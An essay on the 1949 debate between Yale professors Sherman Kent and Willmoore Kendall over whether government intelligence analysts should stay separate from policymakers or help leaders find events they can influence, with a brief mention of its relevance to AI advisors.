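# The Kent–Kendall debate over what strategic intelligence is for

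## Two Yale professors and the new American intelligence service, 1941–1949

The Kent–Kendall debate is a disagreement over what government intelligence analysts are for. It dates from 1949, when Sherman Kent, a historian at Yale, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, and Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist also at Yale, attacked the book in his review "The Function of Intelligence". Kent held that analysts should supply policymakers with sound knowledge of the outside world, and work in a separate organisation so that nobody could distort their findings. Kendall held that analysts should help elected leaders reach their goals abroad, above all by showing them which events the United States could influence, and how.

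The two men were writing about a service the US government had just created, and both had worked in its forerunners. Their disagreement is also relevant to AI advisors, which are AI systems whose answers people use to make decisions but cannot fully check.

### Strategic intelligence and the case for a peacetime service

Strategic intelligence is knowledge of other countries meant for high-level foreign and security policy. Kent's definition leaves out domestic police work, the hunt for foreign spies, and the information a commander needs for the next battle, but it still covers an enormous amount. *The Content of Intelligence*, one of a set of booklets in which the CIA condensed Kent's book for training, gives examples ranging from the depth of water alongside a jetty in Casablanca to the likely leader of the Soviet Union in 1955.

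The analysts who write this material are called its producers, and the officials who use it are called its consumers. Kent's example of a consumer was Under Secretary of State Clayton, who had to defend a request for $350 million in relief money, some of it for China, before a House committee. Clayton needed to know how many Chinese were starving and whether they would accept any staple other than rice. He also needed to know whether famine came every year, because if it did, the United States might be taking on a permanent expense. Answering such questions takes a lot of research, which an under secretary has no time to do.

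When nobody can know the answer to a question for certain, the producer writes an estimate, a reasoned judgment that often concerns what a foreign government intends to do. Kent thought analysts should be able to estimate the chance that Britain would nationalise a given industry within six months, or how the Soviet Union would react if the United States secured rights to naval and air bases across the Mediterranean. He called estimates "shrewd guesses" and defended them by arguing that the only alternative was the crystal ball.

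Before 1941 the United States had no central intelligence organisation. The State Department, the Army and the Navy each gathered their own information, and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December of that year caught all of them by surprise. Kent put much of the blame on the lack of someone "unpleasant and insistent" whose whole job was to keep asking when, where and how Japan would attack. The atomic bomb made another such surprise more dangerous. Ford (1980), in a tribute to Kent, quotes a 1946 article in which Kent called it a "dead certainty" that other countries would soon have the technical secrets, and ranked intelligence among the most vital elements in the nation's survival.

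The argument for keeping a service in peacetime was strong, but Washington took several years to settle on its form. President Truman abolished the wartime agency, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), in October 1945. Early in 1946 he set up a small Central Intelligence Group, with staff on loan from existing departments, and the National Security Act of 1947 replaced it with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Ard (2026), in a review of Peter Grace's history *The Intelligence Intellectuals*, describes the new agency as unsure of its purpose, on shaky terms with Congress and facing resistance from the State and Defense Departments.

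### Kent and the loss of the research branch

Most of what follows about both men comes from two accounts by Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who served under Kent and later taught the agency's course on intelligence successes and failures. The first is *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, written for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, and the second is *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (2002), a portrait of Kent.

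Kent came from a Californian family prominent in business and politics; his father served three terms in Congress. He went to Yale as an undergraduate and stayed for about twenty years, teaching European history and studying nineteenth-century French politics. He graded hard and told his students off-colour stories. In 1941 he set down his rules for historical research in *Writing History*, a manual for undergraduates writing term papers. He told them to test whether a source is authentic, and then to distrust their own liking for convenient answers. Ford, a veteran of the office that Kent later ran at the CIA, thought that in many passages a reader could replace "historian" with "intelligence officer". He picked out one in which Kent tells students to start worrying about their own bigotry just when the evidence seems to force a single conclusion.

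Kent recalled in *The First Year of the Office of National Estimates* that his government service began in the autumn of 1941, largely under the auspices of an old friend, the Harvard historian William Langer. During the war Langer headed the Research and Analysis Branch of the agency that soon became the OSS. Hundreds of historians worked there, along with economists and other scholars. They called themselves the "Bad Eyes Brigade", and Davis calls the index card their most potent weapon.

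Kent made his name in 1942, when the Allies were preparing to invade French North Africa. His team worked around the clock for days and wrote a series of studies of the region's ports and railways in record time, taking much of the material from the Library of Congress. The work was dull and exact. A port study of the kind Kent describes in his book lists the depth of water at low tide, the dockage, cranes and warehouses, the supply of local stevedores, and the repair facilities. According to Kent, the officers who received the North African studies could hardly believe so much useful information existed. He had also learned to manage professors, and even persuaded reluctant economists to work under a historian.

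Kent knew that good information could still miss what the user needed. In *The Content of Intelligence* he describes an officer who had to land men and equipment at Algiers. The officer had the most detailed knowledge of the port, but nobody had told him that enormous wine barrels and bales of straw covered almost every yard of the docks. He also had to get fighter aircraft to a nearby airfield quickly, and he had their wings taken off because he did not know whether the streets were wide enough. At least one route turned out to be amply wide. Kent observed that some facts go missing because no one asks the right question. The story matters to the later debate because it shows that Kent, who defended a separate intelligence organisation, did not think scholars could work well without knowing what their readers were trying to do.

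By 1943 Kent ran the branch's division for Europe and Africa. When Truman abolished the OSS, he kept the research branch, which had about 1,500 people, and moved it to the State Department, where Kent rose to deputy and then acting director of the new Office of Research and Intelligence. The move went badly because State's career diplomats regarded themselves as the leading authorities on foreign countries and saw little need for a large group of academics, some of them foreign-born and some with unorthodox views. The department's solution was to break up the unit and divide its analysts among the regional policy bureaus, where they would work directly under the assistant secretaries. An analyst who studied Argentina, for example, would answer to the official responsible for policy towards Latin America.

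Kent's two superiors quit over the department's treatment of the branch, and Kent himself resigned in the middle of 1946. He wrote that year that appointments and promotions had been glacially slow, and that the irreplaceable professionals had left "in the order of their importance to the organization". Four years later he was still angry, and said the old hands at State had "not demobilized but demolished" the branch. This account is largely Kent's own, passed on by men who admired him. But *The Office of Reports and Estimates*, a history of the CIA's first analytical office, agrees that the transfer to State failed and that the independent capacity for analysis built up during the war had almost disappeared by the beginning of 1946.

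Kent took a post at the new National War College in Washington instead of returning to Yale, and in early 1947 a Guggenheim grant gave him time to write. He drew mainly on his own experience, tested his ideas on former colleagues, and read the War College students' essays on intelligence, which he found "infantile". According to Davis, Kent's first concern was to save the weakening tie between scholarship and national defence. The book was a response to what Kent had watched happen at State, and its case for separation rests partly on that one bitter experience of the opposite arrangement.

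Kent finished the third and final draft of his book late in 1947 and went back to teaching. Publishers hesitated to take a book on intelligence with so little espionage in it, but Princeton University Press brought it out in 1949. Kent returned to government the following year to help run the CIA's new estimates office.

### Kendall's shorter career in intelligence

Kendall was born in Oklahoma in 1909. He was a child prodigy who from the age of four read adult books aloud to his father, a blind Methodist minister. He studied at five universities, including Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and finished the coursework for a doctorate in Romance languages before switching to political philosophy. In the mid-1930s he was on the left, perhaps as a follower of Trotsky. During the 1940s he became a firmly anti-communist conservative, and historians of the American right now count him among its main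 postwar thinkers. He specialized in majority rule, the subject of his book on John Locke, so he was already interested in the relation between experts and elected leaders when he came to intelligence work.

In 1942 Kendall left an assistant professorship at the University of Richmond for the Office of the Coordinator of Inter-American Affairs, a wartime agency for propaganda and psychological warfare in Latin America. He served in Washington and Bogotá. Davis judges that most of his wartime posts were operational. While Kent was describing ports for other people to use, Kendall worked for an organisation that was trying to change what foreigners thought and did. Kendall's views on democracy would account for a good deal of his disagreement with Kent. The difference in their wartime work may explain some of it too, though neither man made that connection himself.

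The reorganisation that sent Kent's branch to the State Department in 1945 also sent Kendall's agency there. For some months of 1946 Kendall headed Latin American research in the office where Kent was, or had just been, a senior official. He saw the same collapse from inside but drew a different lesson from it. In August 1946 he moved to the Central Intelligence Group as chief of the Latin American branch in its analytical office. That office was also unsettled, changing its name in July 1946 and again in October, when it became the Office of Reports and Estimates (Kuhns 2022).

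In 1991, two men who had served there with Kendall told Davis that he was contemptuous of his fellow branch chiefs and his own staff, lectured the few he thought capable of learning on political philosophy, and fought over office privileges as well as substance. Colleagues regularly saw him as an obstacle to getting work done. These memories were some forty-five years old, and Kendall's later quarrels may have coloured them (Yale eventually paid him to give up his tenure), but they fit everything else on record about his temper. In the autumn of 1947 he joined Yale's political science department as an associate professor and continued to do part-time government work on psychological warfare. He had worked in intelligence analysis for about a year in all, compared with nearly five years for Kent.

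### How far there was a debate

Kent came back to Yale that same autumn as a full professor of history. He and Kendall occasionally exchanged views in New Haven and Washington, and Kendall read Kent's manuscript. In the preface, Kent thanked Kendall and three others for their readings and "many kinds of advice", followed by some thirty more "friends, associates, and disputants". Kent seems not to have taken any advice Kendall gave about producers and consumers. Kent's papers hold three drafts of the chapter on that subject, and Davis reports no major changes between them.

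Kendall's review appeared in July 1949 in *World Politics*, a new journal published by Yale's own Institute of International Studies. The journal introduced him as a man who had served in "various government intelligence agencies" (*World Politics*, 1949). Kent tore the review out and kept it. On his copy he mocked Kendall's mention of his experience as an intelligence "official", but he never answered the review in print. Charles Lichtenstein, who had been Kendall's student and remained his colleague, remembered calling Kendall's views "irresponsible" in a private conversation with Kent in the early 1950s. Neither Lichtenstein nor another old colleague could recall hearing Kendall speak of the matter.

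Davis therefore found too little evidence to say that a debate took place in the late 1940s. He also doubts that Kendall spoke for any party in Washington. Official inquiries and reviewers were mostly concerned with what sort of central agency to build and how it should deal with the departments' intelligence units. Supporters of a strong agency had a motive to keep quiet about its influence on policy, since critics were already warning that it would grow powerful enough to threaten American democracy.

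Davis's notes suggest that Kendall was a little less alone than this. Langer, reviewing Kent's book in early 1950, called the relation of intelligence to policymaking "still a burning issue in Washington". Two of the official inquiries had recommended that analysts stop writing reports on their own initiative and instead write what policy officials required. According to Ard, Grace's history shows the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., another OSS veteran, echoing Kendall's complaint that intelligence and policy were intertwined. None of these men took up Kendall's full position, so Davis is probably right that he had no faction behind him.

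Kent never published a reply to Kendall's review, so his answer has to be inferred from his book, which he finished before the review was written, or from his later work at the CIA. The debate got its name later, from the title of Davis's article, which the CIA dates to 1992, after both men had died. Brown was still using a version of the name in 2020, writing of "the Intelligence Debate of 1949" in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*

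## Kent's book: knowledge kept separate from policy

Kent started from what a government needs to know about another country before it acts. Officials who want something abroad must choose between diplomacy, money, threats and force, and the choice depends on how the other country will respond and what it can use to resist. Officials who fear another country need to know what it may do, early enough to prepare. Kent worked out the kinds of knowledge that would serve both purposes, then the research needed to produce them. He did not ask how close the researchers should be to the people they serve until his last chapter.

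The CIA's condensation of the book, *The Content of Intelligence*, keeps Kent's examples and his use of the first person but trims his sentences. McLaughlin (2009), in *Action Memorandum*, quotes the original opening of the last chapter, where Kent says no phase of "the intelligence business" is more important than the relationship with users. The condensation shortens this phrase to "intelligence". Most of the differences seem to be this small, but one reverses a judgment central to Kent's doctrine.

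### Three kinds of knowledge

Kent called the more or less settled facts about a country the basic descriptive element. His model was the handbooks that the warring states compiled on places they expected to fight in or occupy. A typical German one began with frontiers, soils and water supply, went through the population, the economy and the armed forces, and ended with lists of power plants, landing grounds and beaches. The compilers covered each heading in great detail. Under transport, they logged the main roads kilometre by kilometre, noting surface, width, gradients, curves and bridges. A transport officer could then work out how fast the heaviest vehicles could travel between two towns, and how many could pass before the road began to break up.

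Kent's encyclopedias were working documents, and their contents depended on what somebody meant to do. He has analysts look at an airfield in three ways. If an enemy might use it, they ask what aircraft it can take and how well it is placed for supplies. If their own side might bomb it, they ask what it looks like from the air and how quickly the enemy could repair it. If their own side might capture it, they ask whether its workshops would suit their own planes. The wine barrels at Algiers show the method's weakness, since no list of headings covers everything a user might try to do.

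Descriptions also go out of date. Kent wanted what he called the current reportorial element to keep them up to date. It was to follow changes in eight fields, from rising politicians and new weapons to church membership, the silting of harbours and the contents of elementary history textbooks. No staff could watch all of that, and Kent wanted reporters to follow only what bore on national problems that had arisen or seemed to be on the way. Reporters cannot identify those problems from foreign news alone, so they have to know what their own government is worried about.

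The speculative-evaluative element concerns the future, and Kent thought it the rarest thing an intelligence organisation produces. He explained it with an invented country, Great Frusina. Analysts begin with its strategic stature, meaning the influence it could exert in a dispute through persuasion, threats, rewards and war, together with its will and skill in using them. Kent saw no point in calculating a country's power in general, so analysts must have a particular dispute in mind and specify the opponent, time, place and probable means. Stature includes the capacity to mobilise for war. To judge this, Kent told analysts to look for "fat" in the economy (foreign assets, full warehouses, a well-fed population), "slack" (short working weeks, idle labour and plant) and flexibility, such as how readily a typewriter factory could switch to making machine guns.

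Analysts weigh these strengths against Great Frusina's specific vulnerabilities, the points where a small effort would have a disproportionate effect. Kent's peacetime example is the Soviet position on Poland's western border. In 1946 the Soviets were assuring the Poles that they would keep the Oder–Neisse line while telling Germans in the Soviet zone that the matter was still open. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, used a speech at Stuttgart to ask what the Soviets had decided. They had to reassure the Poles and so lost support in Germany, as Byrnes had planned. Finding such an opening comes close to what Kendall would accuse Kent of leaving out, but Kent mostly treats vulnerabilities as one more thing to know before predicting what Great Frusina will do.

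He added that analysts should check that prediction against the country's past behavior, while remembering that it may be about to break with its past. They should also ask how its leaders rate their own strength, because leaders misjudge it, as Germany's and Japan's had.

### Why analysts need guidance

Guidance is Kent's word for what consumers must tell producers about their problems so that the producers' work is usable. Analysts need it early in the research, when a problem has appeared and they have to decide, before collecting any data, which parts of it matter to the United States and which line of approach will help the officials concerned. A mistake at this stage spoils all the work that follows. Kent imagines officials who are revising policy on China and ask for population figures. Dozens of kinds exist, but only one or two bear on the decision, and analysts who sat in on the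 meeting can find out which. Kent complained that officials more often start without the analysts and then, weeks later and facing a deadline, demand a month's work overnight.

Kent explained the guidance he wanted with the example of someone who needs a road. The customer has to tell the contractor which two points the road will join, how much traffic it will carry and how heavy the largest vehicles will be, because it is no use asking only how hard it is to make a road. The contractor then looks at the terrain, the weather and the local labour, and may quote a price the customer can't afford. They bargain over whether two lanes would do instead of three or four, and whether the road could take a longer route with fewer cuttings and steep gradients. Before long the customer is suggesting ways around engineering problems and the contractor is asking about the customer's business. Guidance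 in this sense is a conversation in which the question changes as both sides learn what answering it would take.

In separating knowledge from policy, Kent objected to analysts working under policymakers' command, but he wanted them to know what policymakers were planning. Some military officers held that an intelligence officer who knows his own side's forces and plans will think ahead to the battle, and will underrate the enemy if he expects to win or overrate him if he expects to lose. A commander who accepts this may tell his intelligence staff as little as possible. Kent granted that the reasoning might appeal to a commander, but he thought withholding the information did too much harm, since the officer takes offence and, however hard he works, may produce something useless.

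In practice, small units near the front got plenty of guidance, because everyone shared the same physical danger, while the top levels of a peacetime government got little, though the stakes there were highest. Kent blamed secrecy for much of this. He compared security to armour, which can be piled on until the man inside is perfectly safe but useless. An official who wants to know one small thing about Java may ask for everything about Java to hide his purpose. The analysts then write an encyclopedia, and may well leave out the one paragraph he needed.

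Pride and fear were also obstacles. Officials resented the suggestion that someone else would do their thinking, and they disliked taking risks on the word of people who would not share those risks. On the second point, Kent wrote that he was sure the Light Brigade's intelligence officer was "high on the list of survivors" at Balaclava, a line Ford quotes from the book.

Analysts who never learn why anyone wants their work eventually stop caring whether it is right. Kent called this irresponsibility and considered it the worst sickness an intelligence service could have.

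### Four costs of moving analysts into policy offices

Guidance is valuable and scarce, so the obvious remedy is to break up the intelligence organisation and put its analysts in the offices that make policy, as the State Department did with Kent's old branch in 1946. Kent admitted that this would give analysts all the guidance they wanted, but he went on to describe its disadvantages.

First, the office would take the best analysts for other work. Kent wrote that everyone outside intelligence tends to see its staff as talented people with time on their hands, and that an analyst who moves into operations rarely gets back. Those who remained would also be diverted, though less completely, because a busy office has endless small factual questions, and answering them would break up the long stretches of time that serious research needs. The scattered groups would also lose touch with one another.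 Nobody would make the Argentina specialist compare notes with people who knew an adjoining subject, and without a common organisation the best work would no longer set the standard for the rest. Kent thought good administration could deal with the worst of these three problems, if not all of them.

Kent could find no administrative cure for the remaining problem, which was that analysts would every so often fall in behind their office's policy and produce arguments for it. He thought almost any group with something to get done will sooner or later settle on the course of action it likes best. It usually does so quickly, without many of the relevant facts, and chooses the facts it does use according to its prejudices. The preference becomes the office's "view" and then its "position", and the office develops a "line" to support it. After some time and some outside opposition, the office has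 a policy. Kent compared analysis that serves such a policy to what the Nazis called *kämpfende Wissenschaft*, scholarship in the service of state policy. The usual word now is politicization, the bending of analysis to fit what policymakers want to hear or have already decided. Davis points out that the policy Kent had in mind was not necessarily official US policy, and Kent was at least as worried about the opinions of the people down the corridor.

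Kent did not explain why administration fails here when it can help with the other problems. One plausible reason is that a slanted report looks like any other, whereas a manager can notice that an analyst is missing or count the hours spent on small questions. Another is that the head of the office, who is best placed to correct the report, likes it as it is.

Kent thought even independent analysts could slant their work. Analysts with much the same material had split between supporting Tito and supporting his rival Mihailović, and had fought over aid to China and a Jewish national home in Palestine. He said British intelligence could prove at a moment's notice that Europe had a "soft underbelly" and that every other way in was solid granite. He argued that if scholars slant their work under the best conditions, they will do it more often under a superior who has already made up his mind.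 That is plausible, and his experience at State had given him reason to believe it. His examples show that analysts slant their findings, but because he did not compare the work of separate offices with that of embedded ones, he did not establish how much separation reduces the slanting.

### Lippmann's rule and Kent's compromise

Kent turned for a remedy to the journalist Walter Lippmann, whose *Public Opinion* (1922) has a chapter on the same problem. Lippmann wanted to separate "the staff which executes from the staff which investigates" as absolutely as possible. He thought the two groups should be recruited differently, be paid from different funds where possible, and answer to different heads. Neither should have a stake in the other's success.

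Kent quoted this with approval but did not go quite as far. He recommended the compromise that he said people usually attempted. The government should keep analysts in a separate organisation, with control over their own administration and findings, and try "every known device" to make producers and consumers familiar with each other. Lippmann's last condition fits badly with the rest of Kent's argument. The contractor and the customer do good work because they come to want the same road, and Kent's irresponsible analysts go wrong because they have no part in what their readers are trying to achieve. It is hard to see how analysts who shared their readers' aims could also be indifferent to their readers' success.

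Brown, in War on the Rocks, objects that being close and distant at once "sounds more like Zen kōans than practical policies". This is a little unfair, because Kent wanted analysts to be close to policymakers in what they know but distant in who employs them, and a government can arrange both. An independent auditor works on similar terms. But the condensation doesn't name the "devices", and an analyst who talks to policymakers often enough to learn their questions will also learn their opinions. Kent leaned further towards distance in his later years at the CIA.

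The condensation and the book seem to disagree about which of the two dangers Kent thought was worse. In the condensation, being too far from the users "appears to be a lesser danger" than being too close. But Davis, writing about the book, reports that Kent conceded distance was the greater danger. In *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (2003), Davis again reports that Kent judged distance more harmful, both to analysts and to national security. A revision of the book cannot explain the conflict, since its text stayed essentially the same through every edition.

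Davis is very probably right. Immediately after calling closeness the greater danger, the condensation says that readers should not readily dismiss it, which would be an odd warning to give about the greater danger. Whoever shortened the book probably reversed the comparison, by accident or on purpose. The CIA's training office made the booklets for indoctrination, so some new analysts may have come away thinking that Kent feared closeness to policymakers more than he did. But the ranking matters less to his recommendation than one might expect. He chose separation because people could work at reducing distance, whereas he knew of no way to stop analysts slanting their work for a boss.

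### What counted as good work

Under Kent's test, finished intelligence must be complete, accurate, timely and applicable to a problem that policymakers face or soon will. Anything else is "useless", according to the condensation. In the book, as Davis quotes it, knowledge has to be "capable of serving as a basis for action". So Kendall and Kent agreed that intelligence should be useful.

Kent and Kendall disagreed more about how far analysts should go in making intelligence useful. Kent called analysts' work a service. In the words Davis quotes, they should stand "with the book open at the right page" behind the people who act, and point out the stubborn fact those people may be neglecting. If asked, they should also analyse alternative courses of action without indicating which to choose. Elsewhere the condensation gives analysts a larger role. When policymakers are forming a policy, analysts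 should first examine the situation exhaustively and then explore all the possible solutions impartially. Kent knew that analysts could make one option look far better than the others, and that some had. He still thought excluding them from the discussion was riskier than including them, provided they were people of high intellectual and moral quality. He therefore let analysts take part up to the point of choosing, and relied a good deal on their character to keep them from going further.

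Some parts of the test are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a report arrived on time, and a sailor with a weighted line can check the depth of water at a jetty. Only the user can judge whether the knowledge was complete and applicable, and often only afterwards, as at Algiers. Estimates are even harder to check. Kent conceded that they might not be exactly accurate, and rested their value on sound descriptive data, reliable reporting and careful analysis. He believed that many had come astonishingly close to what happened, but the condensation gives no tally and no method for checking whether events that analysts called likely happened more often than those they called unlikely.

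Kent applied an accuracy standard to facts, judging analysis by whether its statements were true and its probabilities right. For estimates, he had to rely largely on a tradecraft standard, judging analysis by the analysts' sources, their reasoning, and how openly they stated their doubts.

Kent's best argument for tradecraft is a story about what happens when intelligence units leave out footnotes. Before the war, military officers from country Y told officers from country X about the airfields in one of Y's colonies. Some existed, some were about to be built, and others were planned for land Y had not yet bought. An intelligence unit in X reported this accurately, with the source and the dates of the talks. A unit in a third country, Z, copied the information but left out the source and no longer marked the fields for which Y had not yet bought the land. Another unit in Z transferred the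 data to printed cards that had no box for whether an airfield was finished, so the colony appeared to have about fifty more airfields than it did.

Then a third unit in Z inherited the cards and began drawing maps, with symbols for the length of each runway. For the unbuilt fields, the cards listed only the size of the plots, one mile square. The mapmakers assumed that the builders would lay the longest possible runway, along the diagonal. The diagonal is about 7,500 feet, so they used the symbol for runways of 7,000 to 8,000 feet. Forty-eight of the fields they marked with it were never completed.

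A pilot looking at the map would have had no reason to doubt it. Kent thought that omitting the footnote made mistakes more likely and much harder to correct, though he did not blame the error entirely on the omission. A citation would have let a reader go back to the first report in a few minutes. Instead, an expert needed hours to find the mistake and could never reach everyone who had already used the map. But consumers tended to see footnotes as a sign of an academic mind, and security rules often gave analysts a reason to leave them out.

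Another of Kent's examples shows that a check on accuracy can miss why a document matters. During the war an intelligence office circulated a paper about American failures to look after the people of Oran, in Algeria, in the winter of 1943. The office graded it A-3 under the standard code, which used a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the reliability of the content. The source was good, but the evaluator doubted the content, knowing that conditions in Oran were not so bad. One recipient traced the source and found that the paper was an off-the-record speech by an important French official, supposedly a close friend of the United States. The paper mattered because such a man was violently criticising the Americans, but the content grade reflected only whether he was right about Oran, which was a minor question.

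### The consumer who prefers a hunch

Policymakers are free to ignore all this work, and Kent did not want to change that. He wrote that if an analyst reports that the law of gravity is suspended during Lent, nobody has to jump off a roof on Good Friday. But he worried about consumers who overrule analysis for no good reason, and he illustrated this with a story from a children's book by James Willard Schultz.

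Some allied tribes are preparing for war, and their chiefs ask a medicine man, White Antelope, to estimate the enemy's strength. He performs the proper ceremonies and has a vision of a raven feeding on a dead deer. Magpies gather in the trees until there are enough of them, then attack the raven and drive it off. White Antelope concludes that the raven stands for the allies and that they will lose. Bull Head, the supreme commander, replies that he believes the allies are the magpies, and says they will start the next day.

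Kent complains that White Antelope had followed the accepted method, and that Bull Head overruled him because he wanted to go, not because he had any reasoned doubt about White Antelope's data or objectivity. But the story also weakens Kent's case, because the accepted method was reading visions, and Bull Head's interpretation of the birds was worth as much as White Antelope's. An analyst can follow every rule of his trade and still have nothing to offer if the rules have never been tested against what happens.

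Kent left room for intuition. A policymaker who knows a problem thoroughly, and has not spent months buried in its details, may understand it as a whole better than the analysts do. But if he overrules them and turns out to be right, he should think hard about why. In Kent's account, Hitler never did. His early hunches were brilliant, and he took them as proof of a personal gift. In the autumn of 1941 he cut war production, having overestimated his own air force and underestimated the Soviet Union. He also did lasting damage to his staff and intelligence service, because people stop looking for the truth when they know that a hunch will override it. Kent wrote, in a sentence Ford quotes, that once producers see no sense in sending a consumer anything that contradicts his preconceptions, "then intelligence is through". Separate offices and budgets do little to prevent this, since analysts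 who answer to nobody in the policy office still want its officials to read their work.

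## Kendall's review: analysis that shows leaders what they can change

Kendall opened *The Function of Intelligence* (1949) by remarking that Kent seemed to have written three books at once: an introduction for new recruits, a memorandum to colleagues still in Washington from an "Old Hand" who had reflected from a distance, and the same man's attempt to make sense of the work for himself. Kendall found it not perfectly satisfactory as any of these. But he credited Kent with describing intelligence work well enough for a serious public discussion to begin on how intelligence relates to policy in a democracy, which he thought overdue.

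The two men agreed on more than Kendall's tone suggests. Both wanted guidance from policymakers, and both thought analysts were not getting it for major decisions. Neither put much faith in spies. Kendall asked his readers to imagine running a French intelligence agency that wanted to know about events in the United States, and asked whether they would first take out an airmail subscription to the *New York Times* or send four veterans of French military intelligence to hand out money in Washington. Kent also believed, according to Ard, that analysts could get most of what they needed openly.

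Kendall's general complaint was that Kent saw what was wrong with American intelligence but made proposals that would improve it very little. He called Kent's work "not the book of a reformer" (quoted in Brown) and wanted to know what arrangements Kent would set up "if all the resistances were removed" (quoted in Davis).

### A wartime idea carried into peace

Kendall thought Kent had an "essentially wartime conception" of the analyst's role. In a war the government knows who the enemy is and wants to win, so analysts can help by learning everything about the enemy. In peacetime a government has to work out what it wants, and most of the countries it deals with are not enemies. Kendall feared that collecting knowledge about present and possible enemies would draw attention away from "the big job" of shaping America's future place among all other countries.

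Kent had already answered a good part of this. In *The Content of Intelligence* he puts the country's own "positive, outgoing policy" ahead of defence against other states. That policy aims at a better and more secure world order and greater prosperity at home. He also picked a *New York Times* at random and counted between fifty and sixty items that concerned federal officials. The items involved fourteen sovereign states, three dependent territories and five areas under American occupation. One item was about the hearing on relief money for China at which Under Secretary Clayton appeared.

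Kendall was therefore wrong if he meant that Kent cared only about enemies, but he had a point about Kent's methods. Kent's encyclopedias grew out of invasion handbooks, his invented country, Great Frusina, is an opponent to be measured, and he remarked, just before turning to China, that many of his examples so far had come from war. Kendall's main example was France, a friendly country where the United States had a great deal at stake.

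### Documents and theory

Kendall accused Kent of a "crassly empirical conception of the research process", which he thought typical of historians. In *Writing History*, Kent describes research as gathering facts, forming hypotheses from them, and testing those hypotheses for ignorance or bias (quoted in Scoblic's *Beacon and Warning*, 2018). Kendall wanted analysts to use theory in the economist's and sociologist's sense of a general account of what causes what. A researcher with a theory knows which facts to look for before the documents arrive. Kendall noticed that Kent often mentioned social scientists but never wrote of theory or theorists in connection with them.

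Kendall proposed to rescue analysts from "the tidal wave of documents". He would have hired a considerable share of them for their theoretical training and given them conditions in which they could think. They would telephone people in the field for facts about a developing situation, because reports sent from abroad were out of date by the time anyone read them. He also thought Kent was too optimistic about recruitment, since specialists in fields other than history were scarce.

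Parts of Kent's book count against some of these criticisms. He wrote that the social sciences had "advanced prodigiously" in fifty years, most importantly in "prognosis". He wanted an intelligence organisation to resemble a large university faculty, with freedom of inquiry and tolerance for "the queer bird", which is close to the working conditions Kendall asked for. He also had analysts decide which parts of a problem mattered before they gathered data. According to Ard, Grace's history describes Kent's work as emphasising social-science variables and causation.

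Although Kent respects social science, Kendall's objection holds on Kent's use of it. Kent lists in great detail what an analyst should know about Great Frusina, but says much less about how to get from that list to a claim about what makes its government act.

It is unclear whether Kendall's remedy would have worked. Scoblic criticizes Kent for almost the opposite reason than Kendall did, arguing that Kent trusted social science too much and expected a science of prediction that never arrived. Ard, following Grace, adds that the CIA found scientific theories hard to use, partly because readers with deadlines just wanted an answer. Kendall would have had the same trouble, and he wanted to use theory for something harder than forecasting.

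### Absolute and contingent prediction

Kendall's best-known charge was that Kent and the people then running American intelligence had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction". He said they had wanted to eliminate surprise from foreign affairs since Pearl Harbor, and were ashamed of not having told the secretary of state the day and hour of the Bogotá uprising of 1948. He thought they saw the course of events "as a tape all printed up inside a machine", and believed the analyst's job was to tell the planners how the tape read. Kendall wanted analysts to think of events as something the United States could try to influence.

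Kendall distinguished absolute from contingent predictions in a footnote to *The Function of Intelligence*. In an absolute prediction, the analyst says that an event will happen whatever anyone does. Kendall's examples were that Japan will attack Pearl Harbor on a given day at a given hour, and that Charles de Gaulle will come to power six months from today. De Gaulle had resigned as head of the French government in 1946 and was by then leading a large opposition movement. In a contingent prediction, the analyst lists the factors that will determine an event, such as whether and when De Gaulle comes to power, and explains how outsiders can influence each one.

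An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose analysts report a 30 per cent chance that De Gaulle will take power within six months. An American official who wants to keep him out knows the risk but not how to reduce it. Now suppose the analysts have found that the French government's survival depends on the price of bread, and that American wheat would bring the price down. They put De Gaulle's chances at 15 per cent if Washington sends the wheat and 40 per cent if it doesn't. The official can use these estimates to decide whether to send it.

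Both reports can be correct. If there is a 40 per cent chance that Washington will send the wheat, De Gaulle's overall chance is 0.4 × 15 plus 0.6 × 40, or 30 per cent. The simple forecast therefore depended on an unstated guess about what the United States would do, even though the official receiving it was about to make that decision.

The contingent report takes more knowledge to write. The analysts must know that expensive bread causes French governments to fall, not just that the two tend to occur together. If a weak coalition causes both, cheaper bread won't save the government. Records of past crises show which things happened together, but the analysts need some theory of how they are connected to say what would have happened if someone had intervened. Kendall's demand for theory and his attack on prediction therefore support each other. The analysts must also know their own side's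 options, including how much wheat the United States can spare, how soon the ships could arrive, and whether Congress would pay for it.

Brown explains contingent prediction as prediction where the outcome depends on several interacting variables, which leaves out Kendall's point. Tomorrow's weather depends on many interacting variables, but a forecast of rain is still absolute in Kendall's sense because nobody can prevent the rain.

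The tape is an unfair picture of Kent's view. In a passage Scoblic quotes, Kent says that some problems of national survival call for estimates of other states' "probable responses to acts which we ourselves plan to initiate". He also thought well-informed analysts should be able to guess what a country would do "in any circumstance whatsoever". Kent's predictions would therefore vary with the circumstances, whereas a printed tape has only one reading. He also admired Byrnes for making the Soviets choose between the Poles and the Germans, which was a successful attempt to change events.

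Kent and Kendall reason in opposite directions. In Kent's account, policymakers think of an act and analysts estimate the response. In Kendall's, leaders name an outcome they want and analysts look for acts that would bring it about, which could give the leaders ideas they didn't already have.

The Pearl Harbor example is evidence against Kendall's view. If someone had told the Navy the day and hour of the attack, the warning would have been enormously valuable even without advice on how to change Japan's mind, because the Navy could have had its ships at sea and its planes in the air. A government that can't prevent an event can often reduce the damage. The warning is useful only because the United States can act on it, as Kendall might reply, but the analyst needn't know what action to take, since the admirals already do. Kendall's objection is much stronger when leaders have time to act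 but don't know what would work, as with De Gaulle.

### Research that stops at the three-mile limit

Kent's definition of strategic intelligence leaves out knowledge of the United States. Kendall mocked the result as research that "must stop short at the 3-mile limit", then the edge of American territorial waters, even when the researcher's question leads across it. He complained that intelligence reports considered only the American policy in force, because alternatives counted as domestic matters. In the wheat example, analysts who may not ask what Washington might do cannot write the contingent report at all, and can write the absolute one only by guessing.

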